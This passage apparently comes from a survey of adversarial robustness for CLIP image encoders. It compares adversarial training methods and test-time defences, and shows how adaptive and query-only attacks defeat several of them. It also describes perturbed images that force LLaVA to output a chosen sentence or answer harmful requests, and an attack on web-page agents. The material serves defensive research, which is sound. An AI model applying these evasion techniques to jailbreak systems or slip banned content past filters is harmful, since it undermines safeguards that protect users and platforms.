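Schlarmann and colleagues blame the fixed list of prompts. TeCoA's loss depends only on how an image compares with ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so training is free to distort its similarity to any other text, such as the name of a car model. Their own method, FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), uses neither text nor labels. If φ₀ is the original image encoder and φ the copy being trained, its loss is

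$$L_{\mathrm{FARE}}=\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\|\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi_0(x)\|_2^2$$

The attack searches for the perturbation that moves the new embedding furthest from the original embedding of the clean image, and training reduces that distance. Since δ = 0 is one of the permitted perturbations, a small loss also means that the clean image's embedding has hardly changed.

Limiting how far fine-tuning moves an image's embedding protects classes that training never mentioned. Schlarmann and colleagues prove that if fine-tuning moves the unnormalised embedding by a distance d, its cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2d divided by the length of the original embedding. In a hypothetical example, if an embedding of length 20 moves by 0.1, each similarity changes by at most 0.01. A class that led by more than 0.02 would then still rank first, whatever the list of classes.

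In practice, training moves the embeddings much further than that, but FARE moves them less than TeCoA does. After training at 4/255, the average squared distance from the original embedding on clean ImageNet images was 48 for FARE and 293 for TeCoA. Under attack, it was 82 for FARE, 335 for TeCoA and 904 for ordinary CLIP.

The table compares the two methods on CLIP's ViT-L/14. Both trained the model for two passes over ImageNet with ten-step attacks, which took about 0.2% as much computation as CLIP's original training. The robust accuracies come from the same two AutoAttack attacks, and the averages cover the 13 datasets other than ImageNet.

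| Method | Training budget | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 2/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 2/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 2/255 | 80.2 | 62.3 | 37.3 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE | 2/255 | 74.2 | 46.1 | 16.6 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA | 4/255 | 75.2 | 60.6 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
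| FARE | 4/255 | 70.4 | 52.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

TeCoA, which was trained with ImageNet labels, does better on ImageNet. On the other datasets, FARE has about 7 points higher clean accuracy and similar robust accuracy, except that the FARE model trained at 2/255 is clearly less robust when attacked at 4/255.

FARE's half-point lead in the last column comes almost entirely from PCAM, a two-class dataset of tissue images. Without PCAM, FARE averages 31.0% at 4/255 and TeCoA 30.9%. FARE scores 50% on PCAM with or without an attack, the same as guessing. A model that gives every image the same answer would score equally well, and no attack could lower its score.

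### The price in clean accuracy

Some loss of clean accuracy is hard to avoid. As a made-up example, suppose an object's outline identifies its class 85% of the time and its fine texture 95% of the time, but an attacker can change the texture within the budget. A classifier that relies on texture gets 95% on clean images and 0% under attack, while one that relies on the outline gets 85% on both. Adversarial training pushes a model to rely on the outline, and a larger training budget lets the attacker change more of the useful detail. In the table, doubling the training budget lowers both methods' clean accuracy on the other datasets by about 6 points.

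The loss of accuracy varies widely across datasets. TeCoA trained at 4/255 still gets 93% on clean images from STL-10, which contains ten common kinds of object, and 74% under attack at the same budget. On a dataset of car models, it gets 38% on clean images, compared with 78% for ordinary CLIP, and only 8% under attack. Accuracy falls most on classes that differ in small details, and ImageNet provides little training on them.

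FARE has a similar limit. On satellite images, CLIP's accuracy drops from 62.6% to 18.3% with FARE and to 22.5% with TeCoA. FARE trains without labels, so it doesn't depend on ImageNet's classes, but it can preserve embeddings only for the kinds of image it trains on, and satellite images look very different from ImageNet's photographs.

### Delta-CLIP: adversarial training from the start

If the narrow training data are the problem, one could train against attacks on web data from the beginning. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) did this in *Double Visual Defense* with a model called ΔCLIP (Delta-CLIP). They trained it with CLIP's contrastive loss, but on images perturbed in each batch to make the model match them to the wrong captions.

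The data were the image-text pairs of DataComp-1B, with half the captions from the web and half written by a model. Attacking the image encoder at every step multiplies the cost, so the team began with small images and weak attacks:

1. 5.12 billion training examples at 112 × 112 pixels, with two attack steps and a budget of 4/255.
2. 512 million at 224 × 224 pixels, with three steps and the same budget.
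3. 128 million at 336 × 336 pixels, with four steps and a budget of 8/255.

Delta-CLIP uses a frozen text encoder that was pretrained on clean data. Its training also included a loss for generating captions, because early experiments suggested that this improved both clean and robust accuracy. Delta-CLIP processed over 2,000 times as many images in training as FARE did in fine-tuning.

Wang, Xie and colleagues tested all the models below with the same two AutoAttack attacks, at a perturbation limit of 4/255. The TeCoA and FARE versions shown were trained at that limit. The last two columns are averages over nine datasets, including cars, flowers, aircraft and satellite images.

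| Model | Image encoder | Data for adversarial training | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, robust | Nine datasets, clean | Nine datasets, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | None | 76.6 | 0.0 | 72.7 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet with labels | 74.9 | 42.5 | 47.8 | 23.3 |
| FARE | ViT-L/14 | ImageNet without labels | 70.8 | 35.4 | 56.6 | 23.8 |
| Delta-CLIP | ViT-H/14, 336 pixels | DataComp-1B | 74.8 | 60.0 | 73.0 | 56.3 |

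Delta-CLIP more than doubles the robust accuracy of the fine-tuned models on the nine datasets. On cars, its accuracy is 91.7% on clean images and 88.0% under attack. These results are the best evidence that adversarial training can protect tasks outside the training set, but the protection isn't universal. On satellite images, Delta-CLIP's accuracy falls from 37.8% on clean images to 5.0% under attack.

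The comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from starting adversarial training early, because Delta-CLIP also has a larger encoder, higher resolution, more data and richer captions. Adversarially fine-tuning an ordinary ViT-H/14 on DataComp-1B would separate these effects, but the study doesn't include such a model. It also doesn't include the same encoder trained on the same data without attacks. Wang, Xie and colleagues describe the loss in clean accuracy as little or none, but they compare Delta-CLIP with OpenAI's smaller, older model. An ordinary ViT-H/14 trained on DataComp-1B would probably be more accurate than that model, so the true loss is probably larger.

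The same results allow a limited comparison with supervised adversarial training. On ImageNet, TeCoA is in effect a supervised classifier, because it learned from ImageNet's labels and its class weights never change. Delta-CLIP never used those labels, yet it beats TeCoA by 17.5 points at the same budget. FARE, which used ImageNet's images but not the labels, scores 7 points below TeCoA. Labels therefore help when the training images are the same, but a large and varied training set can outweigh that benefit. TeCoA is a weak example of supervised training, though, because it trains for only two passes, whereas Schlarmann and colleagues mention robust ImageNet classifiers trained for 300. Delta-CLIP's lead over the best supervised classifiers must be smaller, if it exists at all.

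### Systems that use the encoder

Adversarial training might also protect tasks other than classification, such as those performed by LLaVA, which uses the embeddings from CLIP's image encoder before normalisation. TeCoA's loss does not depend on the length of these embeddings, so training can change it arbitrarily. FARE preserves both their length and direction, so its encoder can replace the original without retraining LLaVA.

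Schlarmann and colleagues used an attack that made LLaVA produce a chosen sentence every time. After they replaced its image encoder with a TeCoA or FARE encoder trained at 4/255, the attack never succeeded at budgets of 2/255 or 4/255. The robust encoders also reduced the effect of images designed to make LLaVA answer harmful requests. At 16/255, such images raised harmful answers from 12 to 24 out of 40 with the original encoder, but only from 13 to 15 with FARE. Schlarmann and colleagues caution that better attacks of this kind may appear.

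Even when an attack fails, the model's answer may not be useful. With TeCoA's encoder, LLaVA often described things that were not in the picture, even for unaltered images. Wang, Xie and colleagues therefore also scored the captions. On clean photographs, the caption score was 122 with the original encoder, 107 with FARE and 120 with Delta-CLIP. Under an attack at 4/255, the scores were 4, 53 and 100. Delta-CLIP had an advantage because the team trained LLaVA to work with it, whereas FARE simply replaced the original encoder.

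Training LLaVA itself against attacks failed completely with ordinary CLIP as the encoder, but made the Delta-CLIP version more robust at large budgets. At a budget of 16/255, attacks meant to produce a particular sentence succeeded 65% of the time against LLaVA with FARE and 3% against the most robust version. Once tiny pixel changes stopped working against this version, some of the perturbations contained visible fragments of the target sentence.

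### Cheaper attempts to keep CLIP's generality

Few groups have the computing power to train Delta-CLIP, which took a week on a large cluster of Google's TPU chips. Most other work improves fine-tuning instead. PMG-AFT adds a penalty to TeCoA when the class probabilities drift from those of the original CLIP. TGA-ZSR, which Yu, Zhang and Xu introduced in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need* (2024), uses the text embedding of the correct class to map which parts of the image matter. Its loss keeps the map of an attacked image close to the one from the original CLIP. In their tests, TGA-ZSR's clean accuracy was 3.4 points below FARE's and its robust accuracy was 23.8 points above.

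*Finetune Like You Pretrain* (Xing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces AdvFLYP, which changes both the fine-tuning data and the loss. It fine-tunes CLIP on attacked images from one million web image-text pairs, using the contrastive loss from CLIP's original training. The attack perturbs all the images in a batch jointly to disrupt CLIP's matching of images with captions. A fuller version also penalizes changes in the image embeddings and the matching probabilities.

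The earlier methods were retrained on ImageNet for comparison. All the models in the table use CLIP's ViT-B/32 and were trained on two-step attacks with a perturbation limit of 1/255. The averages cover 14 datasets, not including ImageNet, and the test attacks have the same limit.

| Method | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 |
| FARE | 59.5 | 21.9 | 21.0 |
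| TeCoA | 51.4 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.3 | 35.9 | 33.9 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3 | 37.9 | 0.1 |
| AdvFLYP | 54.3 | 36.0 | 34.9 |
| AdvFLYP with both penalties | 55.8 | 39.2 | 37.7 |

TGA-ZSR's robust accuracy falls from 38% under PGD to almost zero under AutoAttack with the same perturbation budget. This suggests that PGD failed to find perturbations that fool the model, so the PGD score cannot count as evidence of robustness. The result may be specific to this retrained version. Yu, Zhang and Xu trained the original on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 100,000 small images in 200 classes, and also tested it with AutoAttack. Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen note in *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) that TGA-ZSR's settings work less well on the full ImageNet.

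AdvFLYP improves on TeCoA in both clean and robust accuracy, and experiments suggest that its varied web data matter more than its contrastive loss. When Xing and colleagues applied the same loss to ImageNet with class names as captions, robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 31.2%, slightly below TeCoA's. Detailed captions from a vision-language model helped, but less than web pairs did. Adding more web pairs steadily improved both clean and robust accuracy. Training the text encoder as well lowered robust accuracy from 37.7% to 33.9%, presumably because the attacks change only the image, so the text encoder didn't need fixing.

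The improvement is modest next to Delta-CLIP's, and it depends on a small perturbation budget. At 4/255, the best of these models kept only about 4% accuracy under AutoAttack. The ranking of the older methods is also uncertain. FARE is 11 points behind TeCoA here, but the two were level at 38% when Schlarmann and colleagues trained the same encoder at the same budget with ten attack steps. Training settings can evidently affect robustness as much as the choice of method does.

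The newest of these methods aims to lose less clean accuracy. *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models* (2026) fine-tunes a ViT-B/16 on Conceptual Captions and reports higher clean accuracy than TeCoA, FARE, AdvFLYP and four other methods in most comparisons. However, higher clean accuracy alone doesn't show a better trade-off with robustness, since ordinary CLIP also has high clean accuracy.

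### Borrowing robustness from another CLIP model

Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026) observe in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* that a perturbation computed for one CLIP model often fails against another with a different encoder. An ordinary CLIP model can therefore act as a teacher without adversarial training. Their method computes a perturbed image to attack the ViT-B/32 they want to protect, gives that image to an ordinary ViT-B/16 teacher, and trains the ViT-B/32 to match the teacher's class probabilities.

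This damaged clean accuracy when used alone. The method therefore starts with a phase at a low learning rate, in which the teacher receives the clean image, and saves an average of the resulting models. At the start of each pass in the main phase, it averages the current weights equally with those of the saved model. This resembles the weight averaging that restores accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning. Across 16 datasets, clean accuracy was 57.8%, compared with 59.9% for ordinary CLIP and 47.0% for TeCoA.

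The evidence for robustness is much weaker. Robust accuracy at 1/255 averaged 35.2% under ten-step PGD but 11.4% under two AutoAttack attacks. The PGD attack seems to have been faulty, because undefended CLIP kept 42% accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas Xing and colleagues measured less than 1% with the same encoder, budget and number of steps.

Fu and colleagues also report 42.5% robust accuracy against an adaptive attack that uses the gradients of both the teacher and the protected model. Accuracy was lower under plain PGD, so the supposedly stronger adaptive attack was weaker. The teacher is not used after training, and including it only diverts the attack from the model that makes the prediction. The AutoAttack figure is the best estimate of the method's robust accuracy, and it is about twice the 5.6% that PMG-AFT scored in the same test.

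### Does the training help with natural shifts?

In their 2026 audit, Jia and colleagues tested whether models trained to resist tiny perturbations also cope better with difficult photographs. The four FARE and two TeCoA models they tested mostly did worse than ordinary CLIP, averaging 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on RTA-100, a set of photographs of objects with misleading words attached. Heatmaps of the image regions behind each of the robust models' predictions still highlighted the written words, though less sharply.

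These are averages over groups of models, and the groups may differ in more than their training. The clean accuracies that Wang, Xie and colleagues report allow a closer comparison because the first five rows below all use the ViT-L/14. The last column applies the ImageNetV2 baseline from the earlier sections.

| Model | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ImageNet-R | Sketch | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A | Effective robustness, ImageNetV2 |
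|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 75.5 | 69.8 | 87.8 | 59.6 | 68.9 | 70.8 | +6.4 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.1 | 70.5 | 80.1 | 58.4 | 47.6 | 32.5 | +1.6 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.5 | 67.3 | 85.5 | 59.7 | 53.4 | 40.6 | +5.1 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 74.9 | 64.1 | 74.4 | 54.2 | 39.6 | 19.8 | +1.4 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.8 | 62.2 | 80.2 | 56.7 | 43.9 | 23.7 | +4.1 |
| Delta-CLIP (ViT-H/14) | 74.8 | 66.7 | 91.3 | 68.3 | 63.3 | 46.1 | +4.1 |

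The ImageNetV2 results follow the same pattern as ordinary fine-tuning. TeCoA, which trains on ImageNet's labels, loses most of CLIP's effective robustness, while FARE, which trains without them, keeps most of it.

Adversarial training itself is a likelier cause of the losses on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A than labels or ImageNet's photographs, because it teaches the encoder to disregard fine detail. The encoder may need that detail to identify the small or partly hidden objects in ImageNet-A. Sketches contain little fine texture, and the FARE models lose at most 3 points on them. Labels can't explain the losses, because FARE trains without labels and still, at 2/255, falls 30 points below CLIP on ImageNet-A while staying within about a point of it on ImageNet. A larger perturbation budget in training makes the loss worse. ImageNet's photographs are not the main reason either, since AdvFLYP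 trained on web images and still lowered the ViT-B/32's accuracy from 29.7% to 13.3% on ImageNet-A and from 33.3% to 22.4% on ObjectNet.

Delta-CLIP does better than OpenAI's ViT-L/14 on drawings and artworks and worse on the three sets of photographs. On ImageNet-A, it scores 46.1% and OpenAI's model scores 70.8%, but an ordinary ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-400M scores 46.5%. OpenAI's training data seem to suit ImageNet-A unusually well, so this gap may have little to do with adversarial training.

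## Do defences applied at test time hold against an informed attacker?

A test-time defence acts when CLIP receives an image and leaves its training unchanged. Unlike adversarial training, it requires no retraining and usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images by only a few points. The reported gains are large. *ATAC* (Su and Balogh, 2025) reports 80.9% robust accuracy at a budget of 4/255, compared with 0.1% for undefended CLIP.

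Most of these figures come from attacks on CLIP alone, by an attacker who has CLIP's weights but does not know a defence is in use. Accuracy is much lower against attackers who do know, wherever researchers have measured it, and is sometimes zero.

### Four ways to undo an attack

Fu's survey separates defences that adjust parameters, such as the prompts, for each image from those that leave all parameters fixed. Of the four methods below, only R-TPT adjusts parameters.

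**Perturbing the image again.** Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, introduced the test-time counterattack, or TTC. They had noticed that weak random noise moves the embedding of an attacked image less than that of a clean one, which they call false stability. If f(x) is the embedding of image x and n is the noise, they measure the relative movement

$$r=\frac{\|f(x+n)-f(x)\|}{\|f(x)\|}$$

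TTC then works as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to 4/255 to the image and compute r.
2. If r is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify it with the noise left in.
3. Otherwise, take two PGD steps that move the embedding as far as possible from its starting point, within a budget of 4/255.
4. Average the starting noise and the perturbations after each step, with 87% of the weight on the last one, and classify the result.

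The counterattack has no target label, so it moves the embedding away from where the attacker put it, but not necessarily towards the correct class.

**Tuning the prompt.** Sheng, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *R-TPT*, start from test-time prompt tuning (TPT), which adjusts the prompt until the average prediction over many altered copies of the image is more confident. If p_b is the prediction for copy b and p̄ the average over B copies, the entropy H that TPT minimises splits into two parts:

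$$H(\bar p)=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\left[H(p_b)+\mathrm{KL}(p_b\,\|\,\bar p)\right]$$

Entropy is low when a prediction is confident, and the KL term measures how far a copy's prediction is from the average. Cropping an attacked image often weakens the attack, so the model may classify the crops correctly while confidently misclassifying the original. The KL term then pulls the crops' predictions towards an average that the original has distorted. R-TPT drops this term and only makes each copy's prediction more confident. In the final vote, it gives more weight to copies whose embeddings lie close to those of other copies. The attacked original is usually an outlier, so it gets almost no weight.

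Most of the benefit seems to come from the copies and not from the tuning. Over seven datasets, TPT averaged 1.7% robust accuracy, R-TPT 49.9%, and a baseline called Ensemble, presumably an unweighted average over the copies, 44.8%. (These averages leave out an eighth dataset, of aircraft. Robust and clean accuracy are identical there for every method, even undefended CLIP, so the attack apparently never reached those images.)

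**Correcting the embedding.** Su and Balogh's ATAC changes neither the pixels nor the prompts:

1. Make five copies of the image, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction.
2. Compute the shift from the original's embedding to each copy's, and average the five shifts.
3. Measure how closely the shifts agree in direction, using their mean cosine similarity to the average shift. They scatter for a clean image and line up for an attacked one.
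4. If the mean similarity exceeds 0.85, move the original embedding by seven times the average shift.

The factor of seven takes the embedding far past the copies. (The printed formula has the shifts the other way round, which would push the embedding away from the copies. The order given here fits Su and Balogh's account of the step as a reversal of the attack.)

**Purifying the embedding.** Purification tries to undo an attack by moving the input towards what a clean one would look like. In *CLIPure*, Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2025) do this to CLIP's image embedding, using ten updates meant to make it more "likely". CLIPure-Diff estimates this likelihood with a diffusion model taken from the image generator DALL-E 2, while CLIPure-Cos uses the embedding's cosine similarity to the text "a photo of a." At a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues originally reported robust accuracy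 of 88.0% for CLIPure-Diff and 91.1% for CLIPure-Cos.

### Results against an uninformed attacker

In *Backdoor as Probe*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared several defences under the same conditions. Their own method, BaP, edits one layer of the image encoder so that attacked images produce a strong signal in a chosen direction. When the signal exceeds a threshold, BaP moves the embedding away from its current position, much as TTC does, and then moves it one step towards the region where clean images lie. The table shows robust accuracy for CLIP's ViT-L/14 under ten-step PGD at 1/255.

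| Dataset | No defence | TTC | R-TPT | BaP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.6 | 35.8 | 60.0 | 60.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1 | 18.4 | 82.1 | 53.7 |
| Car models | 0.2 | 30.3 | 59.8 | 63.3 |
| Aircraft | 0.0 | 12.1 | 20.7 | 29.2 |
| Satellite images | 0.1 | 7.7 | 33.6 | 24.8 |
| Average of 16 datasets | 1.7 | 28.7 | 60.4 | 54.9 |
| Average on clean images | 68.9 | 62.6 | 68.9 | 67.5 |

ImageNet results alone are a poor guide to whether BaP or R-TPT is the better defence. BaP is slightly ahead on ImageNet, but it leads on only 6 of the 16 datasets and is 5.5 points behind on average. With the smaller ViT-B/16, R-TPT leads on ImageNet by 51.0% to 39.6%, but BaP leads on average by 52.3% to 51.2%.

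TTC also protects far less against stronger attacks. In *FPT-Noise*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) tested it at 1/255 on 16 datasets with a ViT-B/32, and its average accuracy fell from 39.2% under PGD to 6.9% under AutoAttack. At 4/255, Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that a targeted attack from AutoAttack reduced TTC's accuracy to less than 1% on every group of datasets, while R-TPT kept between 23% and 43% and BaP between 8% and 35%.

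The benefit for larger systems is small so far. Wang, Zhang and colleagues attacked LLaVA's captioning at 16/255 with two methods and scored the captions on a scale from 0 to 100. BaP raised the score from 21.1 to 24.6 under one attack and from 19.1 to 23.6 under the other.

Most other recent variants adjust one part of these procedures. *Beyond False Stability* (2026) changes the test that decides when to intervene, basing it on how the embedding responds to stronger noise. *ReACT-CLIP* (2026) also sets the strength of the correction separately for each image, because a fixed strength fails as attacks get stronger. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) uses several views of the image to guide TTC's counterattack, and *Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) varies the counterattack's direction. *SS-TPT* (2026) keeps prompt tuning but rates the quality of each view, so it needs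 only a few. Each of these changes could improve a defence against the usual attacks without making it harder for an informed attacker to evade.

### When the attack gives away the answer

ATAC's average accuracy over 13 datasets is, oddly, higher on attacked images (80.9%) than on clean ones (60.2%). An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so true robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy.

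Su and Balogh traced the problem to the attack. PGD uses the correct label to push the embedding away from the correct class, so the attacked image contains information about its own label. Reversing that push moves the embedding towards the correct class, even for images that CLIP misclassifies when they are unaltered. This also explains why ATAC's accuracy rises with the size of the attack, from 60.0% at 1/255 to 80.9% at 4/255. On six of the datasets, it rose from 81.4% at 4/255 to 88.7% when the attacker could change each colour value by half its full range.

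Attacks that reveal less about the label were more successful. On the same six datasets, ATAC's accuracy fell to 54.1% when PGD stopped as soon as CLIP made a mistake, to 37.5% when the attack did not use labels, and to 35.4% when it targeted a particular wrong class. None of these attacks used knowledge of ATAC.

### Attacks that take the defence into account

Deng and colleagues assume attackers have full access to CLIP's weights but are "unaware of any Test-Time defense operations". *Beyond False Stability* makes the same assumption and calls it realistic. Xing, Zhao and Sebe acknowledge that adaptive attacks have bypassed earlier test-time defences for other models.

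The table shows how defences performed against attacks designed around them. Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) independently retested CLIPure in *TARO*. The last two rows come from *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026), a paper on defending AI agents that work from images of web pages.

| Defence | Test | Budget | Accuracy in the usual test | Accuracy under an adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
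| TTC | Six datasets | 4/255 | 16.5 | 1.3 |
| ATAC | Six datasets | 4/255 | 76.7 | 7.2 |
| BaP | ImageNet | 1/255 | 39.6 | 27.2 |
| CLIPure-Diff | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 88.0 | 0.0 |
| CLIPure-Cos | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 91.1 | 0.0 |
| JPEG compression | 60 web pages | – | 40.0 | 8.3 |
| Random noise | 60 web pages | – | 39.6 | 12.1 |

(The ATAC row gives Su and Balogh's printed averages. Their scores for the individual datasets average 79.7% and 7.7%, which doesn't change the conclusion.)

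Su and Balogh tried two strategies against each defence. The more successful one, shown in the table, accounted for the whole defence procedure. The other was designed to keep the defence from switching on, and left ATAC with 24.3% and TTC with 2.8%. Avoiding detection by ATAC is difficult because the perturbation that makes CLIP err also tends to align the shifts that ATAC looks for.

They describe ATAC's remaining accuracy as nontrivial and count the attack's longer running time as another advantage, but neither offers much protection. The attack took about 0.65 seconds per image and used only ten steps, so an attacker who ran more steps would probably do better.

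BaP seems to hold up best, but the adaptive attack used to test it was incomplete. The attack was designed to fool the edited model while keeping the warning signal low, but it did not account for the correction that follows a warning. Against ATAC, an attack that left out the correction was much weaker than one that included it, so BaP's 27.2% is probably too high as well.

All the R-TPT figures above come from the usual kind of test. Because R-TPT uses random copies of each image, an adaptive attack may need more computation, but it might still succeed.

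Adversarially trained encoders such as FARE and TeCoA face a harder test than ATAC, because an attacker who has their weights has their whole defence. This makes it uneven for Su and Balogh to compare ATAC's 80.9% accuracy with 4.1% for FARE and 8.5% for TeCoA. Under the adaptive attack, which was tested on fewer datasets, ATAC's accuracy is in the same range as theirs.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

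Even an attack that includes the defence can produce a falsely high robustness score. PGD has to compute gradients through both the defence and the encoder. If one step blocks the gradients, PGD has no useful direction to follow, and the image counts as a success for the defence even if some perturbation would fool the model.

Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The classifier behind the rounding is as fragile as before, but the gradient no longer gives PGD a direction to move in.

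Researchers can check for this with a query-only attack, which needs no gradients, or by replacing the blocked step with a smooth approximation when they compute the gradient. *Keep It Real* (2025) did both for defences that compress and rebuild images. One of them, Hyperprior, looked strong under ordinary gradient attacks but failed under these checks. Another kept most of its accuracy, and attacks using its true gradients were usually the most effective, which suggests that its robustness was not an illusion. (These tests used a supervised ResNet, not CLIP.)

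CLIPure is a clear case of hidden gradients. Each purification step follows a gradient, so an attacker has to differentiate through that gradient too. Zhang and colleagues later found that a software setting had prevented this in their tests, and published a correction. A query-only attack reduced CLIPure-Cos to 3.3% on CIFAR-10. CLIPure-Diff kept an average of 59.9% on 13 datasets under the same attack, but fell to 0.1% when an attack approximated the missing gradient. They still describe CLIPure-Diff as "exceedingly robust" in the correction, which is true only against attackers who can't use gradients.

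The correction also explains why CLIPure-Cos had seemed not to reduce clean accuracy. Its updates are so large that the embedding swings back and forth, and after ten updates it points in almost its original direction. CLIPure-Cos was in effect undefended CLIP with its gradients hidden, which was enough to score 91.1% under AutoAttack.

Such errors can persist in later comparisons. *MANI-Pure* (2025) still lists CLIPure at 83% to 92% on CIFAR-10 under attacks that it calls adaptive. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) cites several studies in which AutoAttack overstated the robustness of diffusion-based purifiers for the same reason. Readers can therefore learn little from an attack's name unless the researchers also show that its gradients pass through the defence. Accuracy that rises as the attack gets stronger is a warning sign. CLIPure-Diff originally scored higher at 4/255 than at 2/255 on pictures of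 cars, which Zhang and colleagues first put down to chance.

### Computing cost and harm to clean images

The table gives the time per image relative to undefended CLIP, calculated from the timings in each study.

| Defence | Su and Balogh | Wang, Zhang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| TTC | 5.7 times | 10 times |
| ATAC | 5.1 times | – |
| R-TPT | 252 times | 52 times |
| BaP, clean image | – | 1.1 times |
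| BaP, attacked image | – | 17 times |

R-TPT needs the most computation of these defences because, for every image, it processes dozens of copies (64 in Su and Balogh's tests) and tunes the prompt. BaP adds little computation when attacks are rare, since it corrects only the images it flags. Purifying the pixels with a diffusion model can take thousands of times as long as running CLIP itself. Zhang and colleagues measured 2.2 seconds per image for DiffPure, one such method, and 0.0004 seconds for CLIP.

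Defences can lose a lot of clean accuracy on individual datasets, even when the average looks good. With the ViT-L/14, R-TPT matches undefended CLIP's average clean accuracy but lowers accuracy on satellite images from 54.8% to 38.8%. TTC lowers ImageNet accuracy from 68.1% to 54.7% with the same encoder and from 63.9% to 40.9% with the ViT-B/16. Deng and colleagues found that TTC's noise test often fails to separate clean images from attacked ones, especially when the classes differ in small details, so TTC counterattacks many clean images.

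TTC's usual settings also depend on the attacker's budget, which a real user doesn't know. Tests typically use two counterattack steps at a budget of 1/255 and five at 4/255. Using five steps to be safe lowers accuracy on clean images. On clean pictures of pets, a ViT-B/32 gets 87.4% without a defence, 83.4% with two steps and 64.7% with five. ATAC reduces clean accuracy less, from 62.6% to 60.2% on average, and its largest loss on any dataset is under 6 points.

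### When might an attacker not know about the defence?

Sheng and colleagues defend the usual test on practical grounds. Few organisations can afford to train their own CLIP, so most choose from a small number of public models. An attacker can prepare images against those models without knowing what a company has built around them.

This is reasonable for attacks aimed at many systems at once, such as altered pictures posted online to mislead any filter that uses CLIP. It is also reasonable for a private system that gives outsiders no feedback, if the operator has kept the defence secret. R-TPT or BaP could stop many attacks in these settings, although TTC's results under AutoAttack show that an uninformed attacker may still succeed by using a better method.

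The assumption is much weaker when someone has a strong reason to defeat one system, for example to get banned images past a marketplace's filter. The code for several of these defences is public, so an attacker can guess which one is in use and practise on a copy. If the system runs on the attacker's own phone or other device, they may be able to extract the defence along with the model.

Keeping a defence secret also helps less when outsiders can submit images and see the model's scores. A query-only attack works from the whole system's output, so the attacker doesn't need to know that a defence exists. CLIPure-Cos failed under this kind of attack.
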